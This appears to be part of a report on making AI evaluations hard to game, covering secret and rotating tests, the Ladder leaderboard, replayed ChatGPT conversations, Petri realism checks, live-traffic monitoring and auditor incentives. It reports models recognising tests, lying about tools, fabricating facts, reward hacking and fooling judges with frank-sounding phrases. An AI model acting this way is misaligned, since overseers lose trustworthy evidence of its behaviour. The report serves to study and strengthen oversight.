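How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

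4B · TV(μ, π),

where π is the developer's belief about which tasks will come up and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If the developer's beliefs match what matters in use, the distance is zero and so is the loss. Otherwise the limit can be very loose. In the middle row the distance is about 0.13 and B is 1, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.53, while the actual loss is 0.02.

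The middle row also applies only if the developer is wrong about the test. If the developer correctly guesses what the tester has overlooked, the top row applies instead. A developer that is sure this year's test will resemble last year's has no reason to prepare for anything new.

### How many tasks to use each time

A score based on one task is very noisy, which is a serious drawback if a contract depends on it. If the tester draws k tasks, the variance of the score is roughly σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. But these tests are usually repeated, and in each round the developer sees k more examples of what the tester tends to choose.

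In the repeated game, the developer starts with a belief that matches what matters in use and revises it as it sees more tasks. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks, and the weight it gives to them, as opposed to its original belief, is

kt/(kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks in the universe. With 400 tasks and ten drawn each week, this weight reaches a half after 40 weeks. With 40 drawn each week it takes only ten. The formula assumes that the original belief counts for as much as 400 observed tasks. A developer less attached to its first guess would learn the test's habits sooner.

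New questions on the same subjects stop a developer from memorising answers, but the developer still learns that none of them are about relationships. The tester has to find out what its test neglects, perhaps from reviews of its coverage or reports of models failing in use, and then change the mix of subjects. In the paper's model, the tester finds one gap each round and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to that gap and to similar tasks. If ρ is 0.1, about 35% of the original mix is left after ten rounds and 10% after 22. The test doesn't become perfect, because the corrections are slightly random.

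Correction also makes the developer's knowledge go out of date. In the long run, the developer has the equivalent of only k/ρ useful observations, however many rounds it has watched. Putting this number into the formula above gives the long-run cost of leakage, and adding the noise gives a total cost of

σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k).

The value of k that makes this smallest is

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

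The best number of tasks per round is k*, given the spread of scores σ, the correction rate ρ and the number of tasks |F|. This rule holds only if ρ|F| is greater than σ². Otherwise, raising k always improves the result, so the tester should use as many tasks as it can. The tester is then correcting the test so slowly that the developer will learn it anyway, and a small sample only adds noise.

When scores run from 0 to 1, σ can be at most 0.5. At that value, with 400 tasks, the rule lets a tester show about 3.4 tasks per round if ρ = 0.1 and 4.7 if ρ = 0.2. A tester that corrects its test faster can therefore show more of it.

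| Tasks per round | Noise | Leakage (ρ = 0.1) | Total (ρ = 0.1) | Total (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.136 |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.281 |

These numbers would not work for a pass mark if each task were a single question, because the standard error with three tasks is 0.29, which is too large to judge reliably whether a model meets a 90% threshold. The rule makes more sense if a task is a large set of questions on one subject, because a model's scores should vary less between whole subjects than between single questions. With σ and ρ both at 0.1, k* drops below one, so the tester would examine one subject each round. The standard error would still be ten percentage points, so a regulator that needed a precise figure would have to average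 several rounds or accept more leakage.

The formula also gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of lost value to society, and its leakage term is an upper limit, not an estimate. A tester that cared more about getting each pass or fail right would choose a larger k.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tried out the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions. They then simulated a tester who knew about only four of the skills and so could choose from only 90 tasks in a pool of 400.

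When the tester published its tasks, the simulated developer's model fell well short of the best possible result, no matter how many tasks were published. When the tester chose tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss to society kept growing, and it grew faster when the tester drew more tasks. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell.

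The rule for k* did less well. At ρ = 0.01, it recommended 9.66 tasks per round, about three times the best number in the simulation, which was 3. At ρ = 0.1, it recommended 11.52, about a third of the best number, which was 34. Truong and colleagues consider the rule serviceable, partly because a wide range of values did almost equally well at ρ = 0.1, but errors this large make it a rough guide at best.

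The simulation covers eight capabilities, defined as statistical patterns in right and wrong answers to exam questions, and its developer is an optimisation procedure with no staff or deadlines. Skill at law may well compete with skill at physics for a model's limited capacity, but it is less clear that frankness about money competes with frankness about relationships. If the same training improves both kinds of frankness, a published test would do less harm than the theory suggests, and secrecy would matter less. Nobody seems to have tried the scheme on a real developer, with or without money at stake.

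### The Ladder

A developer can learn from repeated submissions even when the questions are secret. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that limits this. It was meant for machine-learning competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and the site scores them against hidden answers.

"The Ladder" (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how easily someone can exploit exact scores. An entrant who knows none of the answers submits many random lists of answers to yes-or-no questions. About half the lists score slightly better than chance. The entrant keeps those and combines them into one list by taking the most common answer to each question. In an experiment with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard, the combined list scored far better than chance on the leaderboard under Kaggle's method, but no better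 than chance on the other 8,000 questions.

The Ladder defeats this trick by ignoring small improvements. Let L be the new submission's error rate on the hidden questions, R the error rate now on the leaderboard, and η a fixed margin. If

L < R − η,

the leaderboard changes to L, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it goes on showing R. Here is an example with a margin of one percentage point, where the error rate is the share of sycophantic replies.

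| Submission | Error rate | Must be below | Leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | any result counts | 12% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 10% | 11% |

The second submission was better than the first, but the developer can't tell, because it would have seen the same 12% if the second had been much worse.

When a leaderboard reports exact scores, its error under this attack can grow in proportion to √(m/n), where m is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden questions. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(m)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore makes the error with exact scores ten times larger, but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 26%. Honest entrants seem to lose little. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions,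 using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, the final rankings hardly changed.

The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that entered 27 private versions as 27 separate competitors would largely escape the limit, so a tester would have to treat all of a company's versions as one entrant. The Ladder also doesn't stop a developer from learning which subjects come up; changing the mix of tasks is meant to prevent that.

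### Problems that secrecy leaves in place

The evaluation game assumes that a higher score on a task is a real improvement. Secrecy can therefore reduce the error that comes from the choice of test situations, but it doesn't correct a judge that can be fooled by a show of good character. A judge that gives higher scores to replies beginning "I'll be straight with you" will do so on secret questions too. Secrecy might even make such phrases more attractive to a developer, because they work on any question, while a memorised answer is useless once the question changes. This is an inference from the theory, and no experiment has confirmed it.

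A tester could hide the scoring criteria as well. Truong and colleagues cite economics research by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer hides how much each performance measure will count towards a worker's reward. A similar idea, dropping randomly chosen criteria during training, was only a partial remedy.

A secret question can also be easy for the model to recognise as a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which a tester tests one copy of an AI and, if satisfied, releases a second copy. A well-designed test leaves the AI unable to tell which copy it is. Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't achieve this if the questions read like an exam.

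Private tests may also measure something slightly different from the public tests they replace. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and the press, using language models to make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but further from it on the other three.

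One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning. Its private version gave less credit than the public one for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, where the simulated models were already strong, so scores rose but customers were no happier. When the private versions weighted the skills exactly as the public ones did, the consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues built the difference in weights into the simulation, and they offer the result as a hypothesis, not a prediction about real markets. Still, it gives testers a reason to check that secret questions match the published description of the test.

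Outsiders can't easily make that check, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the companies running private tests may have business ties with the developers they rate. They also argue that if such a company sells training data, its expert raters will tend to favour models trained on that data, because the data reflects the raters' tastes.

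The questions may not stay secret from the developer. Testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the developer's computers. *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, acknowledges sending its questions to some models under the provider's standard terms.

### Notice, appeals and public scrutiny

Secrecy is harder to defend when a bad score costs a company money. The company needs to know in advance what the test requires and have a way to challenge the result. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI testing lacks the appeals process that people expect in important exams. A vendor that loses a contract over a score of 88% may suspect that the judge misread a dozen replies, but it can't prove this without seeing the replies.

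Such mistakes do happen. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After researchers corrected errors in the set, Llama made eight times as many mistakes as Claude. The researchers could make these corrections because the questions were public. A private test with similar errors could misrank models for years.

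Organisers can give notice of a test without publishing the questions. Cruz and Aji propose a contest with "surprise in content, predictability in rules". Organisers would publish a syllabus covering the format, time and length limits, and scoring method, but would keep even the types of task secret. That may be fair in a contest, but it is harder to justify in a contract, because a vendor could lose money over a requirement that nobody had announced.

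But a detailed list of subjects would have the same weakness as a fixed published test, since the developer could ignore everything not on the list. A broad definition might avoid both problems. If a contract forbids flattery at the expense of accuracy on any subject, the developer has fair warning that this includes relationships, even if no example mentions them. The tester can then keep the specific subjects and questions secret.

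Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has instead chosen a public, auditable test, described in its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Leading chatbots get the same questions every day, and their answers are rated for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. The first results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover ten weeks of testing. Staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand and published the questions, the chatbots' answers and the full analysis.

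Several of the questions concern disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Readers have good reason to want to see what Full Fact counts as a correct answer, and a secret answer key would invite accusations of bias. Repeating the same questions also makes it easier to see whether a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies. It also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

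Under this design, a developer could correct its answers to the 22 published questions and change nothing else. That would help people who ask about voter ID, but later scores could make the chatbot as a whole look better than it is. Full Fact attaches no fine or contract to its results, so developers have fairly little incentive to do this. If a government began to use the results in purchasing, Full Fact could add unpublished questions of similar difficulty. A growing gap between the two sets of scores would suggest that developers were training for the published questions.

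### Publishing the questions later

Testers can get some of the benefits of both designs by keeping questions secret while they are in use and publishing them afterwards. PeerBench, a prototype built by Wohnig and colleagues, regularly retires questions and publishes them with the models' answers and the scoring records. Developers can practise on the retired questions, and outsiders can look for mistakes and bias. *Know2Guess* (2026) similarly recommends combining a public set for development and auditing with a hidden test that the tester refreshes and releases after a delay.

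If the questions are released only after a delay, the tester could swap some before anyone sees them, perhaps to hide an embarrassing one. A *hash*, a short code computed from a file, guards against this because in practice any change to the file changes the code. Cruz and Aji propose that the organisers publish a hash of the sealed questions before testing begins, so that anyone can later confirm that the released file is the original. They also propose making developers submit a final version of their model before the test, which stops developers from trying many versions and reporting only the best.

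A developer will still study the retired questions to work out what the tester cares about, but much of what it learns will be out of date. If the tester moves 10% of the test's weight each month, only about 28% of the old mix remains after a year. If the mix never changes, a year's delay only means the developer learns it a year later.

Regular replacement makes it harder to compare models tested at different times. A model tested in June faces different questions from one tested in March, and its developer may have learned from the earlier questions. Wohnig and colleagues consider it fairest to test every model at once on questions that are never reused, but developers would then have to wait for the next round. PeerBench is meant to offer both simultaneous and immediate testing and to label each score accordingly, though the prototype prioritises immediate scoring.

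A year's delay is also too long for a company that has just lost a contract. As soon as the tester imposes a penalty, it could instead release the relevant questions and replies to that company, or to an independent reviewer if it wants to reuse the questions. Releasing them to the company would use up part of the question bank in every dispute, and good replacements take a long time to produce. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, Stanford University's collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

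## Evidence from real use, independent auditors and the terms of reward

A developer can take conversations people had with its current model, have a new model answer them, and find out before release how the new model would treat ordinary users. These conversations give testers a steady supply of new questions and remove most of the clues that distinguish a test from real use. But usually only the developer has the conversations, so it matters who runs the test, who pays for it and what follows a bad result.

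### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI introduced *production evaluations* of this kind in December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a later version on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They picked a random user message, deleted everything after it, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge checked the new model's real replies so the researchers could compare them with the forecast.

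When asked whether each transcript was a test, GPT-5.2 said yes for 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones. For conventional tests of coding, mathematics, scheming and reward hacking, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The effect of suspicion is (d − f)Δ. If suspicion made a good reply 50 percentage points more likely, a conventional test that the model spotted 99% of the time would overstate its rate of good replies by about 47 points, while the replayed conversations would be off by about a tenth of a point.

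Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from replaying random conversations with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that earlier models had handled badly. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as well as chance. A test that uses real messages can therefore be a poor guide to real use if the messages were chosen for their difficulty.

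Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. The results for honesty and emotional dependence were particularly uneven.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Old model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
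|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been a valuable warning, since the rate roughly tripled. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can fix, rather than to changes in what users asked. None of the 20 categories covers sycophancy in general, though emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions are closely related to it.

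### Privacy, cost and outside access

OpenAI removed identifying information automatically, used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and published only aggregate results. The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. These protections are sensible, but people who opt out may well be the ones who discuss their health or marriage most frankly, and the forecasts could be less accurate for them.

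The method also needs a very large number of conversations to find rare failures. If a terrible failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a one in ten chance of containing it. Large samples are expensive because a reasoning model has to grade every reply. OpenAI's LASER sampling method selects the conversations most worth evaluating, but this skews the sample, so the measured failure rate is misleading unless the tester corrects for it.

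Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the model had no extra help, its simulated session was mistaken for the real one in 11.6% of paired comparisons. When it had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that perfect imitation would give.

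Outsiders can try the same thing with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of them. The resulting misbehaviour rates were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in real use, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven. Errors were far larger for the misbehaviour most connected with agents. These estimates are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to decide whether a vendor has met a 90% threshold.

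WildChat is also a weak basis for payment because any developer can download it and train on it. Training on private, recent conversations is less worrying, because a fair sample of them would prepare the model for real use. The model could still learn phrases that the judge scores highly. Nobody's payment depended on the forecasts in either study, so neither shows how well replay would work if developers were paid or penalised on the scores.

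### Making invented tests more realistic

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use, so testers have to invent them. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

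Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make these conversations more convincing. A second model checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the tested model, and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding names and background and removing heavy hints that nobody was watching. Across the Claude models tested, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The message check alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%.

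These are relative reductions, so if a model had mentioned a test in 40% of conversations, a 47.3% reduction would still leave 21%. Anthropic expects that unspoken awareness of being tested has also fallen, but it has no firm evidence of how much.

Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Perhaps their suspicions had little effect on their behaviour, or perhaps enough unspoken suspicion remained to keep it the same. Anthropic found something similar when it supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, the share of comparisons in which the simulated conversation passed as the real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often the models cheated did not change significantly.

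Realism checks are beginning to need less computation. Aranguri's measure of suspicion, applied to the sentence "This is clearly a test", separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 before the model had written any reasoning. A tester can therefore discard an unconvincing prompt without generating a response. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities, and a prompt that passes may still arouse suspicion in a form the measure misses.

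### Choices hidden in ordinary tasks

A tester can also make a test less obvious by giving the model a job in which the relevant choice is easy to overlook. In the benchmark Travel Agent Compassion, an AI agent books holiday activities from three options, one of which involves cruelty to animals. Models that advised against elephant treks when a user asked directly still booked them in this task. Nobody had mentioned animal welfare, so the models had to notice the problem themselves. Similarly, our restaurant investor might ask only for help formatting a spreadsheet in which one line moves the whole emergency fund into the restaurant.

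Even these tests can contain clues that they are tests. The benchmark gives every model the same saved results from real web searches, and at least one model noticed that the results were out of date. But Ivanov, who designed a set of hidden-choice tests for scheming called LURE, reports making them indistinguishable from real use.

A disguised choice may also be so well hidden that the model misses it. After Anthropic made the opportunities for misconduct in Petri less prominent, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the opportunity. A score that counts this as good behaviour will favour inattentive models. Testers can ask the model afterwards what it noticed, and report separately the cases where it missed the opportunity.

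OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a hidden-choice test of honesty with a different flaw. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images but removed the images, to see whether it would admit that it couldn't see them. The model invented answers more often than its predecessors, partly because some prompts demanded a fixed format, such as a single whole number, that left no room for an admission. The test therefore measured obedience to formatting instructions as well as honesty, and a more realistic setting wouldn't have fixed that.

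### Watching live traffic

Replies to real users provide the most direct evidence. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. It used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning in large samples from a trial with some users before the full release. The types of deception included false claims about tools, invented citations and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them.

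The model had become less deceptive in use but did worse on the missing-image test. A customer should normally prefer the figure from real traffic, but that figure depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest, and on a monitor built by the company that sells the model.

Sampling live traffic can also replace guesses about how results on a hard test relate to ordinary use. In the same document, OpenAI reports a bias test whose prompts it made about ten times harder than normal traffic, and divides the result by ten to estimate the bias users meet. That estimate may be about right for one model, but a new model could improve on the hard prompts alone, and dividing by ten would then make it look better than it is.

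An outside auditor could sample live traffic without reading anyone's conversations. The auditor would choose the judge and the random sample, the developer would run the check on its own computers, and it would share only the totals. The developer could still omit embarrassing conversations from the records. To guard against this, the auditor could have its own conversations with the AI through ordinary accounts, then check that they appear in the records with the replies unaltered.

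### Complaints and incident reports

Incident reports help testers find problems they never thought to look for. After a long-running model caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures. It says that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is about the most encouraging evidence available that improving a score can also improve the trait it is meant to measure, although OpenAI built the tests, trained the model and judged the result.

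The Georgetown Law Tech Institute wants companies to keep a public log of incidents and fixes, publish summaries of complaints about sycophancy, and tell users directly if they received harmful sycophantic replies. It also wants easy-to-use complaint channels with an anonymous option, and protection for employees who speak up.

The number of reports is a poor thing to punish, however. It is roughly

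reports = conversations × rate of harm × share of harm reported.

Suppose a service has ten million conversations, harm occurs in one in a thousand, and users report 2% of it. The company receives 200 reports. It could halve that number by making the model twice as safe or, for much less money, by moving the complaint button behind three menus so that users report only 1% of harm. A company that makes complaining easier would look worse. Staff can also lower the count by classifying complaints as "feedback", or by settling them on condition that the user keeps quiet.

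Sycophancy makes this problem worse because people who enjoy flattery rarely complain about it. The investor might file a report after losing the emergency fund, but by then may blame the restaurant instead of the chatbot.

A regulator could use reports to discover kinds of failure, then measure how common each one is in a random sample of traffic. It could penalise only concealment. The Georgetown Law Tech Institute suggests testing complaint channels to make sure people can use them, and an auditor could go further by submitting, say, 50 complaints of its own. If only 30 reached the public log, the company would need to explain what happened to the other 20.

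### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence about testers' own incentives comes from audits of factory pollution in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to commission yearly audits, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator tried a different arrangement on a random half of 473 plants.

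In the trial group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants outside the trial group paid about 24,000, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' fees also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

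Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of ordinary plants met the legal limit, and 73% of readings fell in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

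The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the trial probably hadn't just attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, since readings for that air pollutant still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this fall, and capping their most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

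The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Honest reporting jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Higher fees without repeat checks, for example, might just have given dishonest auditors more money.

### What would carry over to AI auditors

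The same conflict of interest applies to AI audits. A developer that hires its own auditor can drop one who reports a bad sycophancy score, and other auditors will notice. It can also choose an auditor whose usual judge is lenient, without asking anyone to lie. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove most of that choice. A regulator could collect the money by charging every developer a flat fee that doesn't depend on the result.

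Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Presumably far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model thoroughly, and some of their staff will have worked for the developers or hope to. An auditor might also need months to understand a complicated system, so it may be better to assign auditors for several years and then rotate them.

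Repeat checks could work better for AI in one respect, because a developer can preserve a model exactly and a second auditor can put the same questions to it the next day, whereas smoke from a chimney changes between visits. The preserved model must be the one customers use. Gujarat's auditors announced their visits in advance, which gave plants time to run their cleaning equipment, and a developer that knew the audit date could similarly switch on an extra filter. Checking the model through ordinary customer accounts would serve as an unannounced visit.

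The judge is a bigger difficulty because respectable harmlessness judges can disagree completely about the same replies, whereas two engineers with the same equipment should agree on how much dust is in the air. Rechecking an audit with a different judge might punish an honest auditor, while rechecking it with the same judge would confirm the judge's mistakes. A sensible arrangement would use the agreed judge to check whether the auditor did the work properly, and a panel of people to check the judge.

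Honest reports also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study, so plant operators had good reason to care what their auditors wrote. An accurate audit of a chatbot might change very little if no buyer or regulator acts on it.

### Pass marks and sliding payments

How a reward is structured affects which developers try to improve. In a hypothetical example, four developers sell chatbots with honesty scores of 82, 86, 89 and 93, and raising a score by x points costs x² thousand dollars. A buyer could offer each developer $25,000 for reaching 90, or $2,000 for every point above 80.

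| Starting score | Final score with pass mark | Payment | Final score with sliding payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 82 | $0 | 83 | $6,000 |
| 86 | 90 | $25,000 | 87 | $14,000 |
| 89 | 90 | $25,000 | 90 | $20,000 |
| 93 | 93 | $25,000 | 94 | $28,000 |

With the pass mark, the first developer makes no effort, because gaining eight points would cost $64,000. The last makes none either, because it has already passed. Only the two just below 90 try to improve. With the sliding payment, every developer improves by one point, because a second would cost more than it earns.

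The buyer pays $75,000 for five points of improvement under the pass mark and $68,000 for four under the sliding payment, so the pass mark isn't obviously a worse bargain. But for a developer at 89.9, the pass mark makes the last tenth of a point worth $25,000, which would pay for a lot of retakes or a search for a phrase the judge likes. Under the sliding payment, that tenth is worth $200. The sliding payment doesn't make real improvement cheaper than the appearance of it, but it removes the special reward for a lucky result or a last-minute trick.

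Gujarat's rules set a fixed pollution limit, and the auditors' false readings clustered just below it. In practice, though, penalties increased with how far a plant exceeded the limit. Plants at up to one and a half times the limit received the most severe penalties in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. Penalties that start this low put little pressure on moderate offenders. The reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

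Some behaviour still needs a minimum standard. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a buyer would want to do more than slightly reduce the developer's bonus. A contract could set firm limits for severe harm and use payments that rise gradually with the score for traits such as warmth or candour, where each small improvement has some value.

### Which scores to reward

The reward should be smaller when the score is easier for a developer to fake. By the earlier formula, the best reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as g, the number of points a unit of display earns, rises from 0.5 to 2. A buyer can roughly estimate g by hiring someone to raise the score without improving the trait. The estimate will probably be too low, because a developer with more money at stake will search for longer.

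Some scores need a limit in both directions. Gujarat's rules set a range for the acidity of waste water because both acid and alkali do damage. Similarly, the Chinese standard rightly sets separate limits on refusing too few dangerous requests and too many safe ones. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because a model that refuses every dangerous request and answers 90% of safe ones would average 95% while refusing twice as many safe requests as the standard allows. A model can also meet both limits and still give evasive stock statements like those of DeepSeek's R1.

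Several measures give better protection than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a reply must pass two judges, and a frank-sounding phrase fools each of them 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the phrase fools both 9% of the time, compared with 30% if they always make the same mistakes. Requiring both to approve also rejects more good replies. If each judge wrongly fails 10% of good replies, independently of the other, together they reject 19%.

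At least one measure should also stay out of training. GPT-5.2 got nearly everything right on two prompt-injection tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that the tests came from the same data it used for training and so don't show how the model would handle new attacks. The results of OpenAI's cyber safety tests are more informative because their data didn't overlap with the training set. The measure should stay out of model selection too, since a developer that uses it to choose among 27 versions is fitting the model to it even without training on it. An outside auditor could keep the measure and use it rarely, much as the low-stakes state exam in Chicago showed what couldn't be seen in the high-stakes scores.

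A buyer can go further and charge the developer for any gap between its test score, S, and a score from real use, U. The payment would be

bS − p(S − U),

where b is the reward for each test point and p the penalty for each point of difference. Real improvement raises both scores by one and earns b. Suppose a unit of display raises the test score by 2 but the score in use by only 0.5. It earns

2(b − p) + 0.5p.

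With no penalty, display earns the developer twice as much as real improvement. Display earns less than real improvement once p is more than two-thirds of b. But if p is greater than b, the developer gains by doing badly on the test, so p has to stay between two-thirds of b and b. The penalty also doesn't deter a trick that fools the judge equally in both places, because the two scores rise together.

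Gujarat's accuracy pay resembled this idea, though it penalised the auditor rather than the plant. The formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. A contract for AI should measure the gap separately for each trait, or a developer could offset an inflated honesty score with an understated warmth score.

The table below compares each design against the three gaps from the sycophancy example: judge error, unrepresentative test situations, and changes in behaviour during testing.

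| Design | Gap it addresses | Gap it leaves | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, private and regularly changed tests | test situations | judge error; behaviour under test | theory and simulation |
| Replayed real conversations | test situations; behaviour under test | judge error; rare failures | moderate, from one developer, with no money at stake |
| Realism checks | behaviour under test | judge error; choice of scenarios | moderate for stated awareness, weak for behaviour |
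| Hidden choices | behaviour under test | models that miss the choice; judge error | weak, from a few benchmarks |
| Samples of live traffic | test situations; behaviour under test | judge error; control of the records | in use, but with little outside checking |
| Incident reports | situations nobody thought to test | harm that nobody reports | weak, mainly one developer's account |
| Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks of auditors | false reporting; choice of a lenient judge or test | mistakes in the agreed judge | none found in AI; one strong trial in pollution |
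| Limits in both directions | judge error that favours one extreme | evasive answers | in force in China, effect unknown |
| Several independent measures | judge error | mistakes the measures share | moderate, from training experiments |
| A measure kept out of training | training for the test situations | judge error, if the judge is the same | moderate for capability, weak for character |
| Penalty for gaps between test and use | test situations; behaviour under test | judge error common to both | theory only |
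| Smaller rewards for scores that are easier to fake | effort wasted on exploiting any gap | the gap itself | theory only |
| Sliding payments | none directly; reduces the value of luck and tricks near a threshold | all three | theory only |
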